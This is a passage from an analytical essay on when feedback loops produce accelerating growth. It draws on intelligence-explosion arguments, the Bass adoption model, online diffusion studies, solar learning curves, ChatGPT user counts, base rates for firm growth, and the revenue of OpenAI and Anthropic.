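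"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the workforce of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to achieve the doubling that the later workforce achieved in two.

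The 18-fold increase in the number of researchers needed to double chip density is weaker evidence against any research explosion than it looks, because density rose so much over the same period. It doubled some 22 times in about 45 years, a roughly four-million-fold rise, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. With a fixed workforce, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the last, and the returns exponent would be about 0.8.

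Suppose, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, that the researchers run on the chips they design, so that each doubling of density also doubles the research workforce. The work gets 14% harder and the workforce gets twice as large, so each doubling takes 57% as long as the last. The exponent is then about 1.8, and the loop runs away. This calculation leaves out factories, money and those physical experiments, so it isn't a forecast for the chip industry, but it illustrates Ord's point that an explosion can happen even while ideas get harder to find. If the 18-fold rise in researchers had produced only four doublings of density, though, each doubling in the thought experiment would take slightly longer than the last.

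Rising difficulty can also push a loop's gain below 1 when the savings from one round of research have to fund the next. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The company pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. Recovering the $5 million takes more than 16 years, so the savings can hardly pay for the next round of research.

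Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten made a more pessimistic argument in 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs, which measure playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the programs' computing power and the performance of their algorithms grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's skill at design grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. In that case dI/dt is proportional to log I, and I grows roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. If a machine at level 2 gains one point a year, a machine at level 1,024 gains only ten, so annual growth falls from 50% to about 1%.

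Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he said nobody could know for sure. The apparent growth rate depends heavily on the units, since the same chess programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Felten's equation also assumes that a designer of a given skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. Chip engineers have added something closer to a fixed percentage, though their numbers have also grown. If machine designers did the same, the equation would become dI/dt = I log I, which is Ord's example of faster-than-exponential growth. The chess record is compatible with both equations, but it gives a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Felten was mainly arguing against the word "unquestionably".

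### A minimum cycle time

Some feedback loops accelerate because each cycle is shorter than the last. Ord describes how an AI explosion of this kind might go if every cycle improved AI by the same percentage. At first people do the research, and progress is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the cycles are as short as they can get, the growth rate stops rising and progress is exponential again, but much faster. Eventually progress nears a ceiling and flattens like a logistic curve.

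Suppose each trip around the loop raises the level by 10%, the first trip takes a year, and every later trip takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum cycle time, infinitely many trips would fit into ten years, and the level would become infinite. With a minimum of one month, the loop reaches that minimum after about nine years, and at the ten-year mark the level is only about 23 times its starting value. The level then roughly triples every year, which is finite growth but much faster than the initial 10% a year.

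The minimum cycle time depends on the loop. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for changes to the software wrapped around a finished model. He expects the loops that take seconds to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself changes. If he is right, the pace of growth depends on the slower loops, and in particular on how far AI can shorten a cycle that now takes months.

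### "It must stop somewhere"

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that every recursive process in the planet's history has met some limit before spiralling completely out of control. This doesn't establish when growth will stop or how high it will get first. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb stops in about a millionth of a second, when the core blows itself apart, but by then it has released enough energy to destroy a city.

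Under the logistic equation, a process whose ceiling is a million times its present level can grow 100,000-fold before its growth rate falls by a tenth. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do and the limits of the available training data. These ceilings could be far apart, and nobody knows which one AI would reach first.

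A ceiling may also apply to one technology rather than to the whole trend. Hubbert correctly predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, and a logistic curve fits traditional extraction very well, but fracking later carried total US production past its old peak. Modis describes this kind of growth as a cascade of S-curves, each starting as the previous one levels off. Chip manufacturers have repeatedly replaced their methods of printing circuits as the old ones neared their limits, and Felten puts the total gain in computing power over several decades at roughly ten-billion-fold. An analyst who correctly predicted each method's ceiling could still have badly misjudged the trend.

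The growth rate of a chain of S-curves rises only if later technologies arrive sooner or add more than earlier ones. If each technology multiplies performance by ten and lasts ten years, the trend is an ordinary exponential of about 26% a year. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes extreme ultraviolet printing as having helped to sustain Moore's Law without speeding it up.

The next technology also has to arrive in time. Modis calculates that the transition is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. Anyone who expects a successor to continue a trend should therefore be able to identify one that is already working on a small scale before the old technology levels off.

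## Growth through adoption: referrals and falling costs

A new product can spread because its users bring in other users, or because each sale makes the next unit cheaper to produce. Startup plans tend to rely on referrals, while falling costs have mattered more for solar panels. Analysts can estimate the strength of either feedback loop from ordinary business data, but nobody could do this for the self-improving AI of the 2008 dispute.

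### Referral

Suppose each new user of an app sends i invitations, and a share c of those invitations bring in another user. The referral rate, i × c, is the loop gain g. With 5 invitations and a 12% success rate, g is 5 × 0.12 = 0.6. The amplification formula 1/(1 − g) then gives 2.5, so an advertisement that brings in 1,000 people leads to 2,500 users in all, including those 1,000.

As with the magazine, growth at this rate depends on advertising. A success rate of 16% would raise the total to five users for each recruit, and above 20% the app would spread by itself.

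This threshold can be easy to miss in a spreadsheet. In *The most common mistake when forecasting growth for new products*, Andrew Chen, a technology investor who once worked on growth at Uber, criticises forecasts that add a fixed percentage to the user count every month. He wants founders to derive the growth rate from things they control, such as the number of invitations and their success rate. He also warns that each way of finding customers eventually stops scaling. Press coverage, for example, may work for the first few months, but then the company needs something else. If a plan shows users growing by 10% a month forever with no advertising, it assumes a referral rate above 1, and the founder should be able to say where those invitations come from.

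The referral rate falls when users leave. Suppose each user sends one invitation a month for up to five months, and a fifth of the remaining users leave after each month. The average user then sends 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 invitations, and the referral rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Each recruit now leads to about 1.7 sign-ups, including their own, and some of those people have already left.

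Invitations to people who already use the app are also wasted. If invitations go to people at random, a referral rate of 1.5 drops to 1 once a third of the population has joined. The app keeps spreading after that because recent joiners are still sending invitations, but under the standard epidemic equations it stops at about 58% of the population. Among real people, growth can stall sooner because friends mostly know the same people.

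*Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) defines network effects as a rise in a product's value to one consumer when more consumers adopt it. The effect is direct for telephones and email, which are more useful when more people have them. It is indirect for DVD players, which became more useful as more films came out on DVD. Network effects can work without recommendations. When shops were switching from videotape to DVD, customers could see which format was winning from the shelf space each had in a rental store.

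These effects can raise a product's referral rate above the threshold of 1 partway through its growth. Suppose again that each new user sends 5 invitations at random, and that non-users accept 12% of them when the app is new. Let the acceptance rate rise linearly as the app spreads, to 24% when a sixth of the population uses it and 60% when two-thirds do. The referral rate starts at 0.6. At one-sixth it is 5 × 0.24 × 5/6 = 1, and at two-thirds it is 5 × 0.60 × 1/3 = 1 again. Between those points the app spreads without help. Before one-sixth it needs advertising or some other push, and many products presumably run out of money at that stage. A founder who claims a network effect therefore has to show how the company will pay for growth until the referral rate reaches 1.

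### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass combined advertising, imitation and the shrinking pool of non-users in one equation:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

F is the share of the eventual market that has already bought the product, so 1 − F is the share still to be won. The coefficient p measures outside influences such as advertising, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. When p is zero, this is the logistic equation. In general, starting from no buyers, the solution is

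F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Researchers have fitted the model to many products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. Typical published values, with time in years, are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, imitation overtakes outside influence after about two years, when 8% of the market has bought. Annual sales peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is 6.2 years, when 46% has bought.

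That fits the history of consumer goods fairly well. According to the marketing course notes *Market Entry and Diffusion*, sales of consumer durables typically grow by 45% a year for eight years. Growth slows when the product has reached 35–50% of its market. Sales then drop by about 15% and stay below their old peak for around five years.

A chart of total buyers in the Bass model looks like a hockey stick for the first several years, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start. With typical coefficients, the number of buyers rises by 138% in the second year, 77% in the third and 33% in the sixth. In *Hockey Stick Growth*, Simpson describes a similar record at Xero, a New Zealand accounting-software company. Xero had 950 subscribers in 2008, about 6,000 in 2009 and 17,000 in 2010, so its growth slowed from over 500% to under 200%. Between 2012 and 2015, subscribers rose from 78,000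 to 475,000, or about 83% a year. On a chart that runs to 2023, the early years look flat. Simpson warns founders with flat numbers not to take comfort from such charts, because companies like Xero were growing from the beginning.

When the Bass model allows for users leaving, adoption levels off at a lower share of the market. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts μF from the growth rate, where μ is the rate at which users leave, and lets those who left rejoin. With the typical coefficients and no random shocks, the product settles at 76% of its market if users leave at a rate of 10% a year, and at 54% if they leave at 20% a year.

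The model is less useful for forecasting than its good fit suggests. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* tested it on twelve innovations and on simulated data, and found that the estimated coefficients are biased and shift systematically as more observations are added. This happens because early sales figures contain too little information, which also makes ceilings hard to estimate from a logistic curve.

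A good fit doesn't show that buyers persuaded one another either. Peres and colleagues describe a rival school of researchers who attribute the S-curve to differences between consumers. If a product's price falls steadily and incomes follow the usual lopsided distribution, sales will follow an S-curve even if customers never talk to each other. Separating the two explanations requires data on who got the product from whom.

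### How far things spread online

In 2012, Goel, Watts and Goldstein did this for seven online products and kinds of content in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*. They started with people who had adopted something independently, traced everyone who adopted it after them through a chain of contacts, and called each such group a cascade. Unlike most earlier research, theirs included cases where adoption didn't spread. The loop gain, g, in the table is a rough calculation from the average cascade size, which should equal 1/(1 − g).

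| What spread | Adoptions | Average cascade size | Implied loop gain | Adoptions at most one step from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness, a charity campaign | 59,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Zync, for watching videos together | 374,000 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 96% |
| The Secretary Game, an online puzzle | 2,900 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 97% |
| News stories on Twitter | 288,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Videos on Twitter | 1.3 million | 1.1 | 0.1 | 96% |
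| Friend Sense, a Facebook app | 2,500 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Yahoo! Voice, paid phone calls | 1.8 million | 1.2 | 0.2 | 94% |

None of them came close to a gain of 1, although several had features designed to make people share them. The Secretary Game, for example, included a request that players pass it on to at least three others. Zync and Friend Sense, which have clear network effects, did best. Yahoo! Voice also has network effects, but it did no better than the Secretary Game.

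The researchers credited each adoption of the Twitter content, Friend Sense and Yahoo! Voice to the first of a person's contacts who had adopted earlier. This probably overstates influence, because friends often like the same things. But the researchers would have missed recommendations made in conversation. They thought these accounted for only a small share of adoptions, and it would take a great many to lift a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 above 1.

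A bigger worry is that viral products might be so rare that seven samples contain none. Most outbreaks of bird flu in people end after one or two cases, but a single pandemic, in 1918, infected hundreds of millions. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, 2016) therefore collected about a billion cascades from a year of Twitter posts that linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites. The average cascade had 1.3 members, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100 members.

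That still left 219,855 large cascades, and the researchers measured how each had spread by the average number of steps between any two of its members. This average is about 2 if everyone got the item from one source, and it rises when people repeatedly pass the item on. For images and videos the median stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 or more. Petitions had a median of 7 or 8, roughly what three or four rounds of branching would produce. A few items did pass from person to person over many rounds, but a cascade's size was almost unrelated to how it spread. Most of the large cascades were large because someone with a huge following had posted the item.

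The researchers also plotted total adoptions over time for a sample of these cascades. The cascade closest to a pure broadcast had a curve of almost the same shape as the one that spread most like a disease. A chart of a company's users therefore can't show whether its growth comes from referrals.

This evidence may apply only partly to products that people use for years. Posting a link is a small act, and most Twitter cascades end within a day or two, whereas someone may recommend a useful app for a decade. The 2012 paper mentions long chains in surveys that pay participants to recruit others, and a chain letter that apparently passed through hundreds of rounds. It suggests that even Gmail and Facebook may owe much of their growth to advertising and press coverage, but it has no data to support this. Referral rates above 1 may occur, but I think a founder who expects one needs direct evidence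 for it.

### Costs that fall with output

Makers of many goods find ways to produce them more cheaply as they gain experience. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output (everything produced so far) doubles. Lower costs allow lower prices, which bring more sales and so add to cumulative output.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on the learning rate and on how strongly buyers respond to price. Let Q be cumulative output and C the unit cost. With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of Q multiplies C by 0.8, so

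C = aQ^(−b), with b = −log₂ 0.8 = 0.322.

Let ε be the elasticity of demand, here the percentage rise in annual sales when the price falls by 1%. If the price stays proportional to the cost, annual sales are proportional to C^(−ε). Annual sales are also the rate at which Q grows, so

dQ/dt = kQ^(0.322ε).

This is the power law from the discussion of returns exponents, with r = 0.322ε. Growth is faster than exponential only if r exceeds 1, which requires an elasticity ε above 1/0.322, or about 3.1.

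The same result follows from a single doubling. For Q to keep growing by the same percentage each year, annual sales must double whenever Q doubles. If each doubling of Q cuts the price by 20% and the elasticity is 2, sales rise by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56. Each doubling then takes 28% longer than the one before, and Q grows roughly as time to the power 2.8. Output keeps rising and costs keep falling with no further help, but the percentage growth rate declines.

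The threshold depends heavily on the learning rate. At 10% the elasticity would have to exceed 6.6, and at 30% only 1.9.

The derivation assumes that producers pass on all their savings, that buyers are equally sensitive to price at every price, that the market has no ceiling, and that costs have no floor. It also assumes that costs depend only on cumulative output, and demand only on price. The assumption that costs depend only on cumulative output is the shakiest, because the data behind a learning curve show only that costs fell while output rose. If some of the fall came from cheaper materials or from research that would have happened anyway, output affects cost less than the curve suggests, and the feedback loop is weaker too.

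Growth is faster if demand also rises for reasons other than falling prices. Suppose rising incomes or government purchases increase demand at any given price by 10% a year. With an elasticity of 2, cumulative output eventually grows by about 31% a year, because the loop raises the yearly growth factor of 1.1 to the power 2.8. This growth would start to fade as soon as demand at a given price stopped rising, but an analyst who saw only the 31% might think the loop could sustain that rate by itself.

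### Solar power and its forecasters

Solar power is the best-known case in which this loop kept going and cautious forecasters were badly wrong. strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?* cites a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual solar growth with the forecasts of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The forecasts looked like steady lines and fell far short of actual growth for 15 years in a row.

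The world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2009. In its outlook that year, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts for 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024, it had roughly 2,200 gigawatts. About 600 of those were added in 2024 alone, more than twice the total capacity the IEA had projected for 2030.

Daniel Gross, who wrote the strategy+business article, blames the habit of extending the recent past in a straight line, and a culture that punishes too much optimism more than too much caution. The IEA has a partial defence, since it presents its outlooks as scenarios based on particular policies rather than as predictions, and governments kept adding policies. This would explain a miss or two, but after 15 misses in the same direction, the agency could have assumed that support for solar would keep growing, or at least that panels would keep getting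 cheaper.

Evidence that solar panels were getting cheaper was available all along, in a record that goes back to the 1970s. Long-run estimates of the learning rate for panels mostly fall between 20% and 25%. At 25%, the elasticity needed for acceleration is 2.4, compared with 3.1 at 20%. But the price of a solar installation also includes land, labour and a grid connection. If panels make up 40% of the total, a 10% fall in their price lowers it by only 4%, and the loop is correspondingly weaker unless the other costs fall too. Gross notes that larger arrays did bring installation costs down.

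Subsidies drove much of the early growth in solar power. In 2000, Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a price well above the market rate for their electricity for twenty years. Temporary support like this can have a lasting effect. Suppose a subsidy cuts the price to buyers by 30% and demand has an elasticity of 2. Annual sales roughly double at once. By the time cumulative output has doubled, costs are 20% lower and sales are 3.2 times their original level. If the government then ends the subsidy, sales fall by half. This badly hurts manufacturers, but sales are still 56% higher than before the subsidy began.

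Gross describes further links that a simple learning curve leaves out. A bigger industry has more money for research and better factories, and more influence when it lobbies for favourable policies. Banks and investment funds developed ways for building owners to install panels at little upfront cost. He finds the same pattern in the American car industry of the 1910s and 1920s, when assembly lines, filling stations, dealers and car loans expanded together.

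Even so, solar capacity hasn't grown at a rising percentage rate. It grew by about 44% a year from 2009 to 2016 and about 28% a year from 2016 to 2024. Forecasters wrongly expected annual installations to level off when they were growing steadily, and they could have avoided that mistake without predicting a sudden bend. A forecaster in 2009 who assumed only 20% annual growth would have expected about 1,060 gigawatts by 2030, still far too low but much closer than 244.

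### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached a million users within five days. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced since then. The last column of the table converts each period's growth to a yearly rate.

| Period | Weekly users | Months | Yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
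| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | 9 | 150% |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | 6 | 300% |
| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 million | 8 | 180% |
| October 2025 to August 2026 | 800 million to 1 billion | 10 | 31% |

Growth sped up in late 2024 and early 2025, which the Bass model with constant coefficients would not produce. Then it slowed sharply. OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), it was still just short of that at the end of July 2026.

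Growth then sped up again. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* dates the 1.2 billion figure to late September. OpenAI described this growth as accelerating, which was true over those two months. Another 20% in the next two months would have brought the total to 1.44 billion by late November. But at a briefing on 2 December, the company still gave the figure as more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

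These are round numbers, and the company chooses when to publish them, so a two-month change is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. Comparing whole years is safer. Weekly users rose by 220% in the year to October 2025, from 250 million to 800 million, and by 50% in the following year. The absolute gain also shrank, from 550 million to 400 million.

ChatGPT may still gain new users by becoming useful for more things. Fry told Kantrowitz that people first used it mainly for help with writing and coding, and that over the past year they had also begun to look up people and places and ask about money and health. But if the number of weekly users doubled three more times, it would exceed the world's population.

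## How often steep growth forecasts come true

Solar power outgrew its forecasts for 15 years, but that case is well known partly because it is unusual. A fairer way to judge a new forecast is to start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases (the reference class). Hanson asked for a record of this kind in 2008. Several such records now exist for companies, though most count how many firms grew fast, regardless of what those firms had predicted.

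The record of achieved growth limits the share of forecasts that can come true, though it doesn't show the actual share. Suppose one firm in 1,000 achieves some very high growth rate and one in 100 forecasts it. If the forecasts contain no information, 0.1% of them come true. If every firm that succeeds had forecast its success, 10% do, which is the upper limit. That limit gets lower as more firms make the same forecast.

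### New firms

Waverly Deutsch teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago, and most of the early-stage business plans she sees show sales of $50 million or more within four or five years. In Chicago Booth's *The Elusive Hockey-Stick Sales Curve*, she compares those plans with the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed nearly 5,000 randomly chosen US companies from their start in 2004 until 2011. Many never hired anyone or sold anything, and others gave unusable answers. Removing them left 1,007 companies.

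Sales at these companies rose in nearly a straight line for four years, then largely flattened. By 2011, 38% had closed, 10% had been sold, and the survivors' average sales had levelled off at just under $900,000. Only 70 companies grew by more than 30% a year for their first three years, and their sales peaked at just under $2.5 million. Three years of 30% growth multiplies sales by only 2.2, which isn't much of a hockey stick. A firm with $200,000 of sales in its first year would have to quadruple its sales every year for four years to pass $50 million in its fifth.

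The flattening is hard to interpret because the fifth year was 2008, when the US was in recession. The sample also contains few of the companies that write such plans. Only six of the 1,007 raised outside equity, whereas investors had usually put tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into the fast growers that founders often cite. Some of those examples are also less impressive than they look. Uber's gross revenue was nearly $4 billion five years in, but it kept only about $500 million after driver pay and discounts.

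The survey is more useful for judging companies whose sales flatten early. Those whose sales levelled off early at less than $400,000 eventually failed, though some took seven years. Deutsch concludes that if a company's sales aren't trending upward after two or three years, they probably never will.

Even the most successful software companies mostly grew more slowly than hockey-stick plans forecast. Bowman (2009), in *Don't break your hockeystick*, cites a count of the most successful US public software companies, of which only 28% reached $50 million in annual sales within six years. Microsoft took eight years and Oracle ten. So even a founder who knew her company would join this group would probably have been wrong to forecast $50 million in five years. Software companies can grow faster now than they could in 2009, but the count shows that a company can become enormous without following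 a hockey stick at the start.

### Established companies

Managers of large companies make similar forecasts for their own boards. In *Strategy Beyond the Hockey Stick* (2018), Chris Bradley, Martin Hirt and Sven Smit of the consultancy McKinsey describe plans in which results dip slightly, to pay for new investment, and then climb steeply. When the climb doesn't come, the managers redraw it from a later starting point. Bradley, Hirt and Smit use the term "hairy back" for a chart of all these plans, which shows a nearly flat line of actual results with the forecasts rising from it.

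They also ranked 2,393 of the world's largest companies by economic profit, which is profit minus the cost of capital. Of the companies in the middle three-fifths in 2000–2004, 8% had reached the top fifth a decade later. Random rankings would have put 20% there. This is a harsh test of growth forecasts, since only a fifth of companies can be in the top fifth however fast they all grow. The odds also varied a lot with the industry's growth and with how boldly a company moved money between its businesses, so 8% is only a starting point for judging a plan.

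A company's past growth helps less than one might expect in predicting its future growth. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok studied US listed companies from 1951 to 1998. About 3% of the companies had above-median earnings growth in each of five consecutive years, close to the 3.1% (1 in 32) expected if each year were a coin toss.

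Sales growth lasted somewhat longer than chance would predict. That makes sense, because a company can keep its sales rising by entering new markets or offering customers easier credit, even if this adds little to profit. The OpenAI forecasts discussed below are for sales, so the coin-toss result for earnings doesn't directly apply to them.

### Forecasts checked against results

Chan and colleagues tested stock analysts' forecasts of how fast companies' earnings would grow over the next few years. The forecasts were too optimistic overall and did little to identify the companies that would grow fastest.

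For *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?* (2010), Gavin Cassar followed a group of people starting businesses in the United States. They overestimated the chance that their business would ever open and, if it did, how much it would sell. Those who had drawn up financial projections were even more optimistic. Making projections may have raised their optimism, or optimistic founders may have been more likely to make projections.

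This selection is even stronger among forecasts written to raise money. A founder who expects $2 million in sales has little reason to approach a venture capital fund, and those who do approach one know that a modest plan will probably fail to win funding. Investors therefore see plans from founders with unusually high hopes, strong reasons to exaggerate and, in some cases, unusually good businesses. Their forecasts are almost certainly too high, even though this group may do better than the base rate for all new firms suggests.

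Venture capital returns show how plans that investors believed turned out. William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf report in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014) that about 55% of US startups first funded between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced roughly half of the money returned. So it can make sense to back a plan that will probably fail. Hanson's imagined firm reasoned the same way, but it had to invent its 0.1%, whereas a venture fund can look up how often such bets have paid off.

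Kerr and colleagues also obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm had given startups when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the investments' eventual performance was only about 0.1, so the scores accounted for around 1% of the variation. The firm had already turned down the companies it thought hopeless, so its judgement was probably better than the correlation suggests. But among plans good enough to fund, experienced investors could hardly tell which few would take off.

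### OpenAI's plan

In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow by 108% a year for five years, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, a report for the investment bank Morgan Stanley, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) compared this forecast with the growth of US public companies since 1950 that began a five-year period with sales of $2–5 billion in 2024 dollars. Across 18,897 such periods, sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company grew by 108% a year.

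By that measure, the forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above average. Growth rates don't follow a bell curve, on which such a result would be practically impossible. As Mauboussin and Callahan note, about 0.1% of companies grew by 55–60% a year, hundreds of times as many as a bell curve with the same average and spread would give, so the count of zero is more informative than the 9.5 figure.

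If something has never happened in N independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N. With N = 18,897, that limit is 0.016%. But the trials here aren't independent, because a company that stays in the size range for ten years contributes ten overlapping periods. The sample contains only 2,229 different companies, and using that number as N raises the limit to 0.13%. This is still very low, but it is about eight times the first limit, and applying it to OpenAI assumes that OpenAI is a typical member of the group.

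Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the exercise with a later starting year, since OpenAI had also forecast sales of $200 billion for 2030. Reaching that from about $13 billion in 2025 requires growth of 72.7% a year. Sales did not grow that fast in any of the nearly 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10–15 billion, or in any of the 16,400 that began with at least $6.5 billion.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) approaches the question through milestones. OpenAI was then planning to go from about $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, or 97% a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade or so:

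| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |
| OpenAI's plan | 3 |

The list could be incomplete, because the search relied largely on asking AI models and then spot-checking their answers. It also depends on which years and countries are counted. Nvidia took eight years, but most of its growth came in two years near the end, when its revenue more than doubled each year from about $28 billion. Including companies outside the United States adds ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which took five years. Neither change adds a company that did it in three years, but a forecaster who had looked only at American companies would have thought five years unprecedented too.

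Rapid growth at this size can also reverse. Epoch AI found only two companies besides Nvidia that had more than doubled their revenue in a year after starting above $10 billion. The drug maker Gilead did it with a new hepatitis C treatment, and the gas exporter Cheniere did it when gas prices spiked. Both companies' revenue levelled off and fell over the next two years.

OpenAI's sales also depend on other companies building data centres on time. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data comparing plans with outcomes for 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. According to Mauboussin and Callahan, 47.9% of the projects came in on budget, 8.5% were on budget and on time, and only 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits. Data centres may do better because builders can repeat a standard design, but they have to wait for chips and electricity.

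Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that AI companies announce huge plans partly to discourage rivals from building. An executive with that aim would publish a high forecast even if she privately expected a lower number.

### What the two companies earned

The clearest evidence is booked revenue, the sales a company records in its accounts for a period. Anthropic disclosed its figures in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the quarterly results, and *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026) gives the annual ones.

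OpenAI's figures are less certain, because the company has not made a comparable public filing. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron made public an audited statement for 2025, and the Financial Times verified it. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table's figures for OpenAI's second quarter and Anthropic's 2024 are calculated from reported growth rates.

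| Booked revenue, billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | about 0.4 |
| 2025 | 13.07 | 4.59 |
| April–June 2026 | about 6.8 | 11.6 |
| July–September 2026 | 10 | 17 |

So far OpenAI has beaten the plan that looked implausible, which called for revenue to grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to about $30 billion. At the start of December, CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That implies about $35 billion for 2026. From there, OpenAI would need to grow by about 69% a year to reach $100 billion in 2028, and by about 61% a year to reach $145 billion in 2029. These rates are still extreme for a company of its size, but well below the original 97% and 108%.

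Anthropic is the more striking case. At the end of 2025 it would have been in Mauboussin and Callahan's group of companies with $2–5 billion in sales. If its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the quarter before, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, nearly eleven times its 2025 total. Even with no growth from 2027 to 2030, its five-year growth rate would be 61% a year, among the highest in the sample. Anyone who had treated the base rate as a ceiling would have been badly wrong within a year. The base rate wasn't wrong, though, because something that happens to fewer than one company in a thousand will still happen to some companies, and people pay attention to those companies.

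Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also made a forecast that came true. In December 2025, he told a reporter that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's a year later was "maybe even the most likely world" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was ahead by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter increase. A 47% rise every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

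### Run rates

Most headlines about these companies use the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is more current than booked revenue but easier to misread. OpenAI's run rate is partly a forecast, because the company adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much its customers will use its products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

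Run rates can be accurate. Anthropic said in late May that its annual run rate had passed $47 billion that month, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic's later filing showed booked revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter around that date, equivalent to $46.4 billion a year.

OpenAI's figures caused more confusion. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, and technology shares fell. Sales hadn't collapsed between the two reports. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that an earlier figure of $68 billion included partners' gross revenue to make it comparable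 with Anthropic's. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of sales made through cloud companies such as Microsoft, while Anthropic counts the full price.

This affects the comparison between the two companies but probably doesn't reverse it. If the ratio of 70 to 50 held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would have been about $14 billion on Anthropic's basis, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

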